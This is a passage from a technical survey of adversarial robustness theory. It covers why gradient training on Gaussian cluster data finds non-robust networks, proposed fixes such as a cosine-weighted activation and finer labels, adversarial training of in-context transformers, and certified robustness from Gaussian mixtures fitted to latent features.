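The experiments show that training can miss a robust classifier, but do not explain how. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a proof for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient training to settle on one kind of solution when many fit the data.

The data come from k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster has the label +1 or −1. The centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. The clusters are therefore far apart, at a distance of order √d.

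Frei and colleagues first construct a robust network with one hidden unit per cluster. The unit for the cluster with centre μⱼ has weights 4μⱼ/d and a bias of −2. An input at μⱼ gives that unit a value of 4 − 2 = 2. Every other unit receives about 0 − 2 and stays inactive. The output is then 2 times the label, and its gradient has length 4/√d, so an attacker needs a perturbation of about √d/2 to bring the output to zero. For noisy inputs, the theorem guarantees robustness to perturbations of up to √d/8.

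Gradient training finds a different network. The second theorem assumes a training set with at least k(ln d)² examples, which is enough to include every cluster, and networks that fit all of it. If each class has at least a share c of the clusters, then with high probability there is one vector z of length at most a constant times

√(d/(c²k))

such that subtracting yz from an input with label y changes the network's prediction for nearly every input. With balanced classes, the attack is therefore shorter than the robust distance by a factor of order √k. The same networks classify clean test inputs almost perfectly.

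The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, provided that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches a low enough loss. It applies to trained networks, unlike the theorems on random weights, and it covers perturbations of test inputs. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) had proved an earlier version that covered only perturbations of the training inputs and required those inputs to be nearly perpendicular to one another, which limits the training set to fewer examples than the input dimension.

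### Averaging over clusters

The proof uses a known result about networks trained with the logistic or exponential loss. Once such a network fits all its training data, the direction of its weights tends towards a solution of the first-order conditions for finding the smallest weights that give every training input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In any such solution, each hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Frei and colleagues show that the weight vectors of the units that favour class +1 together have a large component along every cluster of that class, and likewise for class −1.

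A linear rule that averages over all k clusters shows why this is harmful. Suppose its weights are the sum of yⱼμⱼ/d over the clusters, and the centres are exactly perpendicular. At the centre of any cluster, the score equals the label, 1 or −1. The attacker moves the input along each of the k centres by 1/k of that centre's length, in whichever direction brings the score closer to zero. Each move changes the score by 1/k, so together they bring it to zero. The moves are perpendicular and each has length √d/k, so the whole perturbation has length √(d/k).

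For d = 10,000 and k = 100, each centre has length 100. Ignoring noise, the averaging rule fails at a distance of 10, the robust network at 50, and the nearest-neighbour rule at 71, which is halfway to the closest centre of the other class. The averaging rule is fragile because it responds to all 100 cluster directions at every input, although only one matters there. This is the same weakness as in the ten-thousand-coordinate example, with cluster directions in place of pixels.

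With equal numbers of clusters in the two classes, z also points along the difference between the class means, the same direction as the worst ℓ2 attack in the two-Gaussian model with equal noise. Although the network is nonlinear and a better classifier exists, a single vector still works for every input and every trained network, so the theorem predicts both universal perturbations and attacks that transfer between networks.

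The theorem's conditions are much stricter than those of the simple calculation. With noise of standard deviation 1 and exactly perpendicular centres, even two clusters meet them only if d is at least about 1.4 million. The conditions also imply that a linear rule can separate the data almost perfectly, so classifying it doesn't require a nonlinear network. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds with many more clusters, where no linear rule would work.

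Averaging might explain why the convolutional networks of Richardson and Weiss are easy to fool, but nobody has shown this. Their networks are deeper, and their Gaussians probably don't have nearly perpendicular centres, because all faces look broadly alike. A direct test would change the number of Gaussians per class while keeping the distances between the classes fixed. If averaging is the cause, the networks should become easier to fool as the number grows.

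### How to keep the clusters apart

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose to change the activation function. In their network, the response of a hidden unit with weights w to an input x of length 1 is the usual ReLU response multiplied by

cos^(p−1)(x, w),

where the cosine is that of the angle between x and w. With p = 1, the unit is an ordinary ReLU. With a larger p, it responds strongly only to inputs that point almost the same way as its weights. If a class has 50 perpendicular clusters, for instance, the cosine between one centre and the average direction is 0.14. With p = 3, the extra factor is then 0.02, so a unit that averages over clusters is of little use.

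Min and Vidal compare two constructed classifiers on data with K perpendicular clusters, whose centres have length 1 and whose noise is small. The first has units aligned with the average direction of each class, and a perturbation of length 1/√K can change its output. The second has units aligned with the individual cluster centres and raises their activations to a power p of at least 2. Changing its output takes a perturbation of length √2/2, regardless of K. For K = 100, these lengths are 0.1 and 0.71.

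One unit per cluster isn't enough for robustness. By direct calculation, the second classifier with p = 1 would fail at a perturbation of about 0.14 for 100 balanced clusters. An attacker could slightly activate each of the 50 units of the wrong class, and their small responses would add up. Robustness requires suppressing these responses, which is the role of the power p in Min and Vidal's classifier and of the bias of −2 in the network of Frei and colleagues.

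The proofs concern the two constructed classifiers. Min and Vidal conjecture that gradient training finds the one that uses averages when p = 1 and the one that uses individual centres when p is at least 3, and they support this with a partial analysis and experiments. They also report that their activation made shallow networks much more robust on real datasets. The power p can't be too large, because the units would then respond to almost nothing and the gradient would vanish.

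Finer labels are another remedy. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that gradient descent learns separate cluster features if the training labels identify each input's cluster. Combining the cluster predictions into two classes then gives a classifier with optimal robustness. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, suppresses the small responses in this classifier. The result suggests that binary labels are partly responsible for poor robustness, because they don't require the network to distinguish clusters within a class. But for photographs, someone would have to identify and label the clusters, and a class may not divide neatly into clusters.

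### Transformers that classify from examples

In the cluster models, standard training misses a rule that is both accurate and robust. With correlated noise, standard training can instead fail because the most accurate rule is itself fragile. Kumano studies this second case in transformers.

The transformer receives N labelled examples of a new classification task, followed by an unlabelled query that it has to classify without changing its weights (in-context learning). Every task is a two-Gaussian model with the same μ and Σ, randomly rotated, so the transformer has to infer the rotation from the examples. The attacker perturbs only the query. The transformer uses a simplified, linear form of attention, which makes its output linear in the query.

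Each additional layer can multiply the signal direction μ by the covariance Σ of the examples once more, so after L layers the effective weights can combine μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. The robust-optimal direction (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ is such a combination if L is at least r, the number of different noise variances among the directions that carry signal. A deep enough transformer can therefore implement the best robust rule for every task in the family.

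Kumano proves that adversarial training finds such a transformer, assuming it reaches the minimum of the training loss. With T training tasks, the extra robust error on a new task is at most of order 1/√T + 1/N. Standard training leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless there is no attacker or r is 1. He proves convergence of the training process only for a small case with two layers, r of at most 2, and one trainable matrix.

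One of his experiments has 100 dimensions, ten of which contain signal, with r = 10 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The first two rows of the table are calculated directly from the formulas for the two-Gaussian model. The other rows are his measurements for ten-layer transformers trained on 1,000 tasks with 1,000 examples each.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for clean accuracy | 99.3% | 5% |
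| Best rule for robust accuracy | 94.3% | 77.8% |
| Transformer, standard training | 98.4% | 45.1% |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 94.0% | 77.6% |

The adversarially trained transformer almost matched the best robust rule. In this model, the vulnerability comes from the standard training objective. The standard transformer was far more robust than the rule that is optimal for that objective, probably because it hadn't fully learned to rely on the directions with little noise. Its robust accuracy also tended to fall when it had more examples to learn from, averaging 63.5% with 10 examples and 45.1% with 1,000, although the results varied widely between runs.

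Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on pairs of image classes that they had not seen in training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell by ten percentage points. The direction of these changes agrees with the theory. However, the transformers received each image as 512 principal components, and the attacker perturbed those components instead of the pixels, so the results provide little evidence about networks that process whole images.

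### Are internal features closer to Gaussian?

Pixel values are far from the two-Gaussian model, but a network's internal features may be closer to it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier on this idea. An encoder, a network trained beforehand on other data, turns each image into a list of features. The method fits one Gaussian to the features of each class, with its own mean and covariance, and assigns each image to the class whose Gaussian makes its features most probable.

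For this classifier, they prove a lower limit on the distance to the boundary in feature space,

m / (c + √(c² + κm)).

Here m is the gap between the two highest class scores, c caps how fast the gap can shrink at first, and κ allows for a curved boundary. If two classes share a covariance, κ is zero and the limit equals the exact distance to the flat boundary in the two-Gaussian model. Dividing the limit by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the most that a small change of the image can be magnified in the features, gives a distance in pixels.

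Their main theorem concerns features that are only approximately Gaussian. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and certified accuracy, the share of inputs with a correct and provably stable prediction. If the KL divergence between the true features and the fitted mixture is at most ε (not a perturbation budget here), certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2).

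This guarantee is weak unless the fit is extremely good. A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 10 percentage points, and at 2 or more the theorem guarantees nothing. Divergence also adds up over independent features. If each of 512 features is Gaussian with a standard deviation 5% larger than the fitted one, the total divergence is about 1.26, which allows a loss of 79 points. The classifier could still work well, but the theorem would not explain why.

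The classifier had 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 60.2% certified accuracy for the best earlier method in the comparison. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 45.7% at a budget of 1, well below the 67.0% of a much slower method based on diffusion models. The classifier's certified accuracies are not strictly guaranteed, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the local Lipschitz constant by sampling and do not prove an upper bound for it. If the estimate is too low, the certified distance is too large.

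These experiments fine-tune an adversarially trained encoder with a loss that pushes its features towards a Gaussian shape, so the results do not show that pretrained features are naturally Gaussian. High accuracy is also indirect evidence of Gaussian features, because a classifier that gets the boundaries between classes right can be accurate even if it models the densities wrongly.

Gaussians may fit a network's features better than they fit pixels. Richardson and Weiss used 25 Gaussians to model the images of a single digit, while one Gaussian per class in feature space was enough for 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. But the first model had to generate realistic images, while the second only had to classify them. A fair comparison would fit the same model to the pixels, the original features and the fine-tuned features of the same images, and measure how well each fit predicts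 new images. Even if the Gaussians fit the features perfectly, the encoder would still be vulnerable, because a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the features.
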